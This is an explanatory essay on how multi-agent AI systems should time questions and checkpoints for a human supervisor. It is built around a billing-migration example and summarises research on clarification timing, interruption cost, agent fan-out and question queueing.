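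Having a separate agent look for missing information may work better than having one agent do everything. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on programming problems with details removed. One agent wrote the code while another looked for gaps in the instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions.

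*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives further figures from its June revision. Sonnet solved 54.8% of the problems when it could not ask and 70.4% with the full instructions, so the pair recovered nearly all of the loss. The pair asked on 68.8% of the problems, with about three questions each time. On the rest, it did about as well as an agent that could not ask, so asking there would probably have added little. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the problems, with nearly nine questions each time.

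At six minutes a question, Sonnet's questions would take about 13 minutes per problem, averaged over all problems. If avoiding a failure saves 120 minutes, solving an extra 14.6% of problems saves about 17.5 minutes per problem, so asking is only just worthwhile. Kimi's questions would take about 45 minutes per problem, and its solve rate would have to rise by 38 percentage points to save that much time. A person who receives several questions together may need less than six minutes for each. The results may not apply to unfamiliar work. Trinh and colleagues avoided this set of problems because leading models have memorised many of them, and a model that has memorised a solution has less need to ask.

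### Passing a question up the tree

In these tests, the agent asked someone who had the answer, but a subagent in a task tree asks its parent, which may not have it. The parent should answer only if it has both the knowledge and the authority. Suppose the merging subagent asks whether to split the nine pairs with different tax numbers. The workstream agent may know that some bookkeepers use one address for several firms, but it has no authority to decide which billing mistake the company would rather risk. It may also have the authority to name the exported files but not know which names the accounting program requires, in which case it should look for the answer before asking anyone above it.

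Asking takes less time inside the tree. If a question to the parent agent takes the equivalent of six seconds, and a wrong guess still wastes 120 minutes, the confidence a subagent needs to guess instead of asking rises from 95% to about 99.9%. Subagents should therefore ask their parents about many things that never reach the principal. But this also gives the parent many chances to answer questions it should have passed on, and overconfidence in the parent can keep a good question from the principal as easily as overconfidence in the subagent.

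A question that does go further can change on the way. "Nine merged pairs have different tax numbers. Should we split them?" might become "May we finalise the customer merge?" The principal says yes, and the subagent receives permission for the merge it had questioned. Two agents stand between the subagent and the principal, so a question and its answer pass through four relays. If each relay keeps the meaning 90% of the time, both messages arrive with their meaning intact about 66% of the time.

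Agents that relay a question to the principal should keep its original wording, as they should with caveats in a report. The message should give the options, the evidence and what will happen if nobody answers. Agents should pass the principal's reply back down in the same way, attached to the original question.

An approval for one branch of the tree must not become permission for the others. Suppose the principal lets one subagent delete a table of test invoices. If the orchestrator records this as "The principal approved deleting invoice tables", another subagent could use it to delete the table of real invoices. A safer record specifies the action, the exact table, the agent that may act, any conditions and an expiry time. The program that enforces the fixed rules can check each command against that record, without relying on an agent's summary of it. If the principal wants a general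 policy, such as splitting every pair with different tax numbers, they can state it explicitly.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents discuss pausing. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time in a long task, so Claude should look for ways around the delay, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. But it also says Claude should be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Like Horvitz's approach, this weighs the benefit of pausing against the delay, but without numbers.

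Under the constitution, if an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. Delegation cannot increase anyone's authority. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially approvals of harmful or irreversible actions.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on agreement beforehand. Since its September 2025 edition, it has called for a scope of autonomy that the user and the model both understand. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how much time or money the model may use, and when it must pause. The scope should also end at a set point, after which the model stops unless the user renews it. If the work requires going beyond the scope, the model should raise this with the user. Within the scope,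 the model should still avoid side effects that the user would probably not want, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

An agreed scope gives the agent something definite to check, but it covers only the matters that someone thought to include. Caution at the moment of acting can cover surprises, provided the model recognises that an act is destructive. Both companies leave the model to decide what the user would probably object to and when a question is worth the interruption, and neither sets a numerical threshold.

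These documents describe what the companies want, which is not always what their models do. An agent following either one should pause before deleting the old invoice table. It is less clear that an agent should ask about the merge rule, because merging duplicates is part of the job and the agents can separate the records again until the next billing run. A subagent could follow both documents and never ask about the rule, unless the principal had listed rules for combining customers among the things that need approval.

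## At what point in the work a question or check is worth most

Even if the merge rule is on the list of things that need approval, that doesn't settle when the subagent should ask. If it asks before looking at the data, it may not know that any customers share an e-mail address. If it asks after other subagents have moved the balances, an answer different from what it assumed means hours of repair. Checkpoints involve the same choice, because there is little work to review early on, but correcting a mistake later may mean undoing a lot of it.

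### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it will get 20 steps in a row right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

An early error wastes more work than a late one because the agent builds on it. If the first error spoils its own step and every later one, and the principal checks the work only at the end, the agent wastes an average of 7.8 of the 20 steps. An extra check after step 10 reduces this to about 4.8, assuming the agent makes no new errors when it redoes the spoiled steps.

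These sums overstate the problem for a task tree. If each of the migration's 48 subagents has a 99% chance of doing its subtask correctly, the chance that all 48 succeed is about 62%. But if nobody else uses a subagent's work, its errors can spoil only its own subtask. Errors accumulate along chains in which each step uses the one before it, so the number of agents matters less than how much depends on each result. The sums also treat errors as independent for convenience, although agents notice and repair some of their errors and one misunderstanding can cause several.

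### A method for scheduling checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used this kind of arithmetic to decide when an agent should ask a person to check its work. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to look.

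Participants mostly dealt with errors in the same way. They checked whether the result matched what they wanted and, if it did not, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that step onwards. Participants reached the correction stage in 33 of 40 trials.

Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. Three were in the cooking game, where participants could see that the result was wrong but had expected the agent to fix its own early mistake. The other two were hotel bookings. In some of those, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which is not clearly an error.

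The method finds the schedule that should take the least time. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from there to the end is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time to confirm whether the work is right
- P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right
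- V(j) is the expected time still to come after step j, using the best schedule
- F(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m
- D(m) is the time to inspect every step from i + 1 to m
- K is the time to explain the correction
- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j

After an error at step m, the person has verified the work only up to step m − 1, so the last term is V(m − 1). The formula leaves out the agent's first pass, which takes the same time under any schedule. A program finds the best next check from every earlier point by working backwards from the last step, which always has a check.

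Suppose one part of the migration has two stages, merging customers and then moving their balances. Each stage takes 60 minutes and has an 80% chance of being right. Confirming takes 5 minutes, and so does inspecting a stage. We can leave out K, because someone has to explain every correction no matter when the check happens.

If the person has already verified the merge, the expected time for the second stage is

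V(1) = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + V(1)), so V(1) = 22.5 minutes

Let X be the expected time for the whole job. With a check after each stage,

X = 5 + 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + X), so X = 45 minutes

With a check only at the end, an error in the merge means redoing both stages. There is also a 16% chance that the merge is right and the balances are wrong:

X = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + X) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 22.5), so X = 56 minutes

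The extra check therefore saves 11 minutes on average. If each stage were 95% reliable, the average would be 17.4 minutes with the extra check and 15.8 without it. The two averages are equal when each stage is about 93% reliable.

### What the experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent with planted errors. Each person did every type of task twice, once with checks where the method placed them and once with a check only at the end.

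| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Intermediate checks cut the overall average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

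The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the paired trials all seem to have contained an error. Each person had only one error-free trial, which was not part of the comparison. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. If the checks added 30 seconds to each error-free run, the average saving would fall from 36 seconds to about 14.

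Most of the time saved by intermediate checks was time people would have spent waiting for the agent, whose work took up 78% of the average trial. The checks reduced diagnosis time by 17%, or about four seconds, but people spent longer confirming, so nearly all of the saving came from the agent repeating fewer steps. The method gives a minute of waiting the same weight as a minute of checking. A principal who can do something else while the agents run might therefore prefer fewer checks, even if the job finishes later.

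The experiment compared the method only with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues chose this baseline because most current agents work this way, but almost any sensible check partway through might have beaten it when the error came early. In a simulation, their schedule did only slightly better than random placement with the best average number of checks. A principal could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing roughly the right number of checks, without calculating where each should go.

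The method also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that errors affect later steps, and that the person reviews the work from the beginning. Once someone approves a step, the method treats all the earlier steps as correct. The merge rule doesn't fit these assumptions well, because whether it is right depends partly on which billing mistake the company would rather risk. A principal could also approve the moved balances without noticing that two customers had been merged into one, and would then have no reason to look at the merge again.

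For a 16-step task, the method recommends a check after nearly every step when accuracy per step is 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when accuracy is 99%. As agents improve, saving time becomes a weaker reason for intermediate checks. A stronger reason is that some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of an invoice. The method doesn't account for these errors, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

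### How quickly an answer loses its value

A question can prevent an error that a check would only find afterward, provided the answer arrives in time. Gulati and colleagues measured how much this timing matters, using 84 task variants from the LHAW collection that each had information missing. They supplied the information partway through each run, as if the user had just remembered it, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask for it.

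The study included more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced all four. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The MCP-Atlas tasks are short jobs with software tools, and the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are repairs to real code.

| Missing information | Never told | Told at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
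|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

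A goal is what the agent should produce, such as a spreadsheet file, and an input is where to find something it needs, such as the right database table. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as supplying it at the start, but supplying it from 70% onwards made no difference. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm goals within the first few actions but can ask about inputs until about halfway. Information about inputs may stay useful longer because an agent can find some inputs by exploring.

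The evidence for asking about the goal early is fairly good, but it comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. The tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point nearly always came right after the first action. For a subagent that takes 60 steps, the same result could mean asking by step 1 or by step 6.

The evidence that inputs keep their value longer is weaker. On MCP-Atlas, an input supplied at 30% or 50% raised the success rate by only 0.03, which is about one combination in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, the order was reversed, with a goal supplied at 90% still raising the success rate by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for an input.

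The paper's abstract also claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Supplying a constraint 90% of the way through the task gave a success rate of 0.68, against 0.56 without it, and supplying goals and inputs late also helped. Late answers are probably still useful in programming because the agent can still edit its code, whereas an agent with a short job may already have delivered the wrong thing.

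Even when a late answer is useful, some of the work done before it can be wasted. In a third benchmark, of office tasks, Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that agents took before the answer arrived but did not take in fully informed runs. The share of such actions rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. This is an upper limit on the waste, since some of those actions may have taught the agent something.

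In the office-task sessions where the models could choose to ask for information, the instructions warned them that some might be missing. GPT-5.2 still asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at the halfway point. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, that was far too late to ask about a missing goal. But supplying the goal made no measurable difference at any point in the office tasks, so asking sooner might not have helped. Claude also completed more of the sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), though it asked less often and later.

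### When a person can take a question

Neither study accounted for other work a person might be doing. Participants in the checking experiment only had to supervise, and the runs with supplied information involved no person. A principal with a migration running for hours will probably be busy with other work when a question arrives.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether it helps to wait for a break in that work. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one part ended and the next began. They then interrupted 16 people who were editing a document, summarising a video or searching the web. Each interruption filled the screen with a news story, and the person had to give it a suitable headline. The interruptions came between two parts of the task, in the middle of a part or at a random time, and some trials had none.

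People reported less annoyance, frustration and time pressure when they were interrupted between parts of the task than in the middle of a part. The paper gives the difference in annoyance as both a 56% rise from the best moment to the worst and a 56% reduction from the worst to the best. These cannot both be right, because a 56% rise in one direction is a 36% reduction in the other. The timing of the interruption had no significant effect on how long people took to finish the task or return to it, though the log recorded times only to the nearest second.

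Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest that breaks should be better because people free up mental resources when they finish one task and have not yet committed them to the next.

A question about the migration may be no less disruptive when the principal is already working on the migration. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) tested the effect of a shared topic, though not of breaks between tasks. In the experiment, 48 people answered e-mails as a personnel manager while a supervisor interrupted them about every two minutes. Questions about personnel were about as disruptive as questions about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

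Excluding time spent on the interruptions, people finished in 20.3 minutes when the questions were related to their task, 20.6 when they were unrelated and 22.8 when there were none. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote shorter e-mails and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. If so, a principal could keep up with frequent questions for a while and still find them tiring.

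A working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reports the opposite, that interruptions lengthened the task but did not affect stress. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, names timing as one reason such studies disagree. There is reasonable evidence that interruptions at a break in the task are less unpleasant, but it is less clear whether they save time.

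When an agent runs for only a minute or two, people may never start anything else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily agent users about these short waits. Ten often watched the agent, which tended to feel like a waste of time, and eleven switched to other work, which could hold their attention for longer than they intended. The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat where a second model read the work in progress and listed decisions the user's instructions had left open, along with ideas for what to do next. The user could discuss them in the panel or ignore them.

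Sixteen people tried making short videos or web programs with and without the panel, with 119 waits in total. The median wait was 72 seconds with the panel and 76 without it. People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel, compared with 35% without it, and said their attention was less fragmented. While the agent was still working, six people discovered decisions they did not want. But people also rated the work as more mentally demanding with the panel, with a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it.

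The panel let people choose when to look at a decision, which avoids having to predict a good moment for them. However, Pu, Cai and colleagues measured people's attention and opinions, but not the quality of what they made. Each session involved one agent and lasted about an hour, and some participants said novelty had made them more engaged. A list of decisions that people may ignore also doesn't protect against an irreversible act unless the agent waits for an answer.

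### When the work and the person need different moments

The best time to ask a question for the sake of the work can be when the person is busy with something else. Suppose the subagent chooses its merge rule at 10:05, while the principal is halfway through writing a contract. Asking immediately is best for the migration, because other agents haven't yet used the merged records, but the principal would be better off getting the question after finishing the contract.

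Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, recommend holding interruptions until a better moment in the person's task. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast the expected repair time grows. Suppose the principal would give up 6 minutes to avoid an interruption in the middle of the contract. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance they will want a different merge rule, and that each minute of delay adds 2 minutes of repair if they do. Each minute of waiting then adds an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes of repair, so the subagent should wait if a break is likely within 6 / 0.4 = 15 minutes. If the contract will take two more hours, waiting would add an average of 48 minutes of repair, and the subagent should interrupt.

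The orchestrator can often avoid this choice by changing the order of the work. It can pause only the agents that need the merged records and have the others export files or look up missing currencies. The amount to repair stops growing while the question is unanswered, though the migration may finish later if the other agents run out of work. Deleting the old invoice table is even easier to postpone because no other agent needs it gone, so the principal could answer that question in the evening or the next day.

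### Checkpoints in the billing migration

The principal who has one hour for the migration could divide it like this.

| When the principal checks | What they decide | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents start | Which billing mistake to risk, and which customer numbers must stay the same | 10 minutes |
| After a trial merge, before any balances move | Whether the merge rule is right | 20 minutes |
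| After every invoice has copied, before the deletion | Whether to delete the old invoice table | 10 minutes |
| After a trial billing run, before the real one | Whether the invoices look right | 20 minutes |

The conversation before work starts settles the goal. Nobody knows yet which customers share an e-mail address, but the principal can already say that sending a customer two invoices is better than sending an invoice to the wrong customer. A subagent whose brief includes that preference might choose a more cautious rule without having to ask.

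Other work begins to depend on the rule at the trial merge. By the earlier figures, changing a wrong rule then would waste 4 hours. Suppose changing it would waste 20 hours after the balances have moved and the full 40 after the billing run. If there is a one-in-five chance that the principal wants a different rule, the average loss is 0.8 hours at the trial merge, 4 hours after the balances move and 8 hours after the billing run.

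At the trial merge, the subagent should compare the tax numbers in all 412 merged pairs, then show the principal the nine pairs whose numbers differ, plus a few ordinary ones in case the comparison missed something. A random sample of 20 pairs would have only about a 36% chance of including any of the nine.

The principal should decide whether to delete the old table only after all 31,260 invoices are in the new system. If they approved the deletion at nine in the morning, they would do so before anyone knew that 56 invoices would fail to copy. Because the trial billing run comes late, an error it reveals may take a long time to repair. But it can reveal problems that no earlier check could, such as one subagent filing invoices under customer numbers that another has replaced. It is also the last chance to correct an invoice before a customer opens it.

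The file names don't need a checkpoint. The orchestrator can ask the accounting department whether any program depends on them, and otherwise list them in the final report.

Planned checkpoints also let the principal arrange their work around the migration. The trial merge is the hardest to fit in, because nobody knows exactly when it will be ready and other agents may have to wait for the principal's answer. If the orchestrator expects it between 10:00 and 10:30, the principal could answer e-mails then and leave the contract until the afternoon.

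## How many agents share one person's attention

The checkpoint plan assumes that the principal supervises a single migration, whose questions arrive one at a time. If several agents ask at once, all but one have to wait, even if each has picked the best moment for its own work.

### Fan-out

Researchers first met this problem with robots. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can do useful work unattended and how much of the person's time it then needs:

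fan-out = time unattended / time needed from the person + 1

Suppose each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention. While one agent runs, the person can serve five others for 4 minutes each, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. For one person to serve all 55 agents in the billing migration, each agent would have to run for 54 × 4 = 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours, between requests. Most subagents therefore have to take their questions to a parent agent.

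Six agents are too many in practice, because the formula works only if each agent needs help just as the person becomes free. If running and answering times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following an exponential distribution, a standard queueing calculation for six agents gives an average of 4.0 running, 0.8 being helped and 1.2 waiting. Requests wait nearly 6 minutes on average, yet the person has nothing to do 19% of the time, because the requests come in clusters.

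Switching between agents lowers the fan-out further. If the person needs 2 minutes to recall what each agent was doing, every visit takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3. If the person can spend only half their time on the agents, 4 minutes of answering takes 8 minutes and the fan-out is 3.5.

Fan-out is also risky to use as a target. An agent that never asks questions can run unattended indefinitely, and an agent building on a wrong merge rule looks as independent as one using the correct rule.

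### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a company whose agents do more work than its employees can attend to. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people, added up the running time of agents and subagents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes.

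Agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. This may be less wasteful than it sounds, because an idle agent does little harm unless somebody needs its result. Diario TI describes the time as spent waiting for new instructions, which could include sessions that had finished their work and that nobody needed to resume. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

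Most of these employees could not read everything their agents write. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Some staff have responded by building a triage agent, which sorts other agents' requests by how soon they need attention. One engineer explained why by comparing the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. A triage agent can sort such requests only if they include the facts that distinguish them, such as what work has stopped and what will happen if nobody answers.

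Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for activity that includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions.

### When an agent should search, work or ask

An agent that lacks a fact may not need to ask the principal, because the answer may be in an old e-mail or database. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that can look for answers themselves or ask a person they all share. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the currency of some invoices. Time is divided into periods, and each goes as follows.

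1. A central controller decides which questions to submit, without knowing whether the person is available.
2. The person is available with a fixed probability. If available, they answer at most one question, which need not be the oldest.
3. Each agent searches the records, does work that does not depend on the missing information, or waits.
4. If a search succeeds while the agent's question is still waiting, the agent withdraws the question.

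The controller is designed to minimize a total penalty for delays to tasks (weighted more heavily for urgent ones), searches, interruptions from new questions and the time the person spends answering.

Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. Let p be the chance that they do, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

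q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The top line is the chance that the information is there, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom line is the chance that k searches fail for any reason. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

- first search: 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30
- second search, after one failure: 0.15 / 0.70 = 0.21
- third search, after two failures: 0.075 / 0.55 = 0.14

Suppose an agent has asked its question, has no other work left and finds the person unavailable. It should search again if

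q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of one period's delay, a the chance that the person is available in a period, and c the cost of a search. The bracket is what a successful search saves, since the average wait for the person is 1/a periods. With η = w = 1 and a = 0.5, that saving is 3. If a search costs 0.1, the agent should keep going until five searches have failed. A sixth would have about a 2.2% chance of success, which is worth only 0.067.

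In the model, an agent can be better off asking a person sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and one search will show whether it is. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because waiting for the person would waste its time. If the person is there to answer, an agent with work left should ask at once and carry on working, because a search would take it away from that work. In one example, this raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

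Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because an agent can then ask early and keep searching. In the same example, it lowers the average total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person answers more often. Counting questions is therefore not enough to judge how well agents use a principal's attention.

### Why the agents cannot rank their questions separately

A simple queue would score each question by urgency and have the person answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score based on each task alone gives the best order in every case. Their example has three tasks and a person who can answer one question per period.

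| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The next table shows the average total cost of answering each question first and then making the best choices.

| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which is more urgent. When C, the least urgent of the three, is also waiting, the person should answer B first. If the person answers A first while B's agent searches, there is a 90% chance that B and C will both still need the person. If the person answers B first while A's agent searches, there is only a 25% chance that A and C will both still need them. A fixed score would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one.

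Comparing every possible plan soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. The method that Wang, Liu and Wang propose considers tasks in pairs. For tasks i and j, it works out the lowest average cost when they share one person and subtracts their costs when each has a person of its own:

price of sharing = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

Suppose the person is available in half of the periods, and two tasks are both stuck until the person answers. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. The person should answer the task with the larger loss first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person's attention loses an average of 1 × 2 = 2 units.

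The controller estimates future cost by adding up the costs of the single tasks and of all pairs of tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. For 48 tasks, which form 1,128 pairs, a personal computer needed 1.3 seconds of preparation and then 44 milliseconds per decision.

### How much coordination saves

Wang, Liu and Wang tested the method on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost. The method's cost was 0.07% above that minimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was also lower than that of three simple rules.

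| Simple rule | Average saving from the pairwise method |
|---|---|
| Ask about everything, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Ask about everything in random order | 30.6% |

A version of the method that weighed searching against asking for each task, but ignored the delay to other tasks, achieved most of this saving. The pair prices saved only 1.1% compared with that version. In simulations of larger sets, however, their advantage grew from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with a few agents may therefore need only a sensible rule for each agent, while coordination should matter more in a tree the size of the billing migration.

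The researchers also ran the method with real language-model agents running gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver by a deadline it hadn't been told. It could search packets of documents, some of which held only outdated or irrelevant deadlines, or ask a person. A script played the person and always gave the right answer. The test covered four settings, each with ten sets of four purchases.

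When the scripted person was available in a quarter of the periods and searching was expensive, the pair prices saved 11.2% on average. The savings had a standard deviation of 27.2%, mainly because costs depended on when the person was available. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the pair prices saved nothing. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and rejected every packet that lacked the real deadline. The experiment therefore tests the scheduling fairly but shows little about what happens when agents misread the records.

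The model leaves out much of what makes supervision difficult. Every answer and every successful search is correct, and agents never act on guesses they may have to undo. The person answers one question at a time and is equally likely to be available in any period, whereas people tend to check in for a while and answer several questions together. The controller also needs to know the probabilities. When it underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the version without pair prices did slightly better. The most important limitation for the billing migration is that every agent in the model knows what information it lacks, while the subagent that wrote the merge rule may not.

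### Helping people supervise several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents side by side and coordinated them themselves. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most each developer had ever run was generally between three and eight, although one had sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Even at these numbers, developers missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what.

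The researchers grouped what the developers did about this into five practices:

- planning, which means dividing the work and noting which parts depend on others
- isolating, which means keeping agents from interfering with each other's files
- logging, which means saving enough context to return to a session later
- observing, which means seeing the state of every agent
- triaging, which means deciding which agent to attend to next

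They then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each run, and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for the user. Sixteen developers did comparable coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of work) at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. They reported less switching and less effort keeping track, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

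However, the developers did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, the result fits Endsley's distinction between perceiving facts and comprehending them. A dashboard can show the principal that an agent has stopped without showing enough about the work for them to correct it. Long and colleagues recommend giving people an easy way back from the overview to the code and other evidence. The tasks were short, and because the tool combined three components, the overall result does not show how much each one helped.

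Working at full capacity can also be unpleasant. One interviewee who ran five or six agents at a time described answering their questions or redirecting them almost constantly. An Anthropic employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey, 20% of the company's staff said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said heavy use of agents was making people's work more solitary (Rogelberg, 2026).

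These accounts make strain plausible, but they don't show how common it is or how many agents it takes to cause it. Wilmers and colleagues drew on only 17 interviews, at a company that builds the agents and expects its staff to use them. The survey answer describes a change in the work, which some people may have welcomed.

### One queue for all the questions

If each of the migration's 48 subagents asked the principal one question that took six minutes to answer, answering them all would take 4.8 hours. The orchestrator should therefore put every question that its agents cannot settle into one queue. A principal with several jobs running needs a single queue for all of them, because two orchestrators can interrupt at the same moment even if each sends only its most urgent question. Wang, Liu and Wang likewise recommend that systems coordinate questions centrally.

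Here is what the queue might contain in the early afternoon.

| Question | Work that has stopped | Answer needed by | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we split the 32 doubtful pairs of customers? | Moving their balances | 17:00 | Split them |
| Which currency applies to the 1,108 invoices that list none? | Copying those invoices | 17:00 | Leave them out of tonight's billing run |
| May we delete the old invoice table? | None | No deadline | Keep it |

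The label "urgent" gives the orchestrator little to compare, so the middle columns give facts instead. The orchestrator should also review the order whenever an agent adds or withdraws a question because, as with tasks A, B and C, a new question can change which of the older ones should come first.

Merging duplicate questions can save more time than ordering them carefully. If eight subagents each find invoices without a currency, answering eight separate questions would take the principal 48 minutes, while answering a combined one might take six. The combined question should keep each subagent's list of invoices separate so the principal can see whether some, such as those from a foreign branch, may need a different answer. Requests for permission need more care, since "May I delete this table?" can refer to a different table each time.

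Batching saves the time that the principal spends returning to the migration, but it makes the earlier questions wait. Suppose a question arrives every T minutes, returning to the migration takes S minutes, and each minute of waiting costs d minutes of work. In batches of n, the cost per question, apart from answering it, is

S/n + d × T × (n − 1)/2

The batch size that loses the least time is about √(2S / (dT)). With S = 5, T = 20 and d = 0.02, the best batch is five questions, and the lost time per question is 1.8 minutes, compared with 5 when questions are asked one at a time. But by the earlier figures, each minute of delay to the merge rule question adds 0.4 minutes of repair on average. With d = 0.4 the formula gives a batch of about one, so the orchestrator should send that question by itself and save the others for the next batch.

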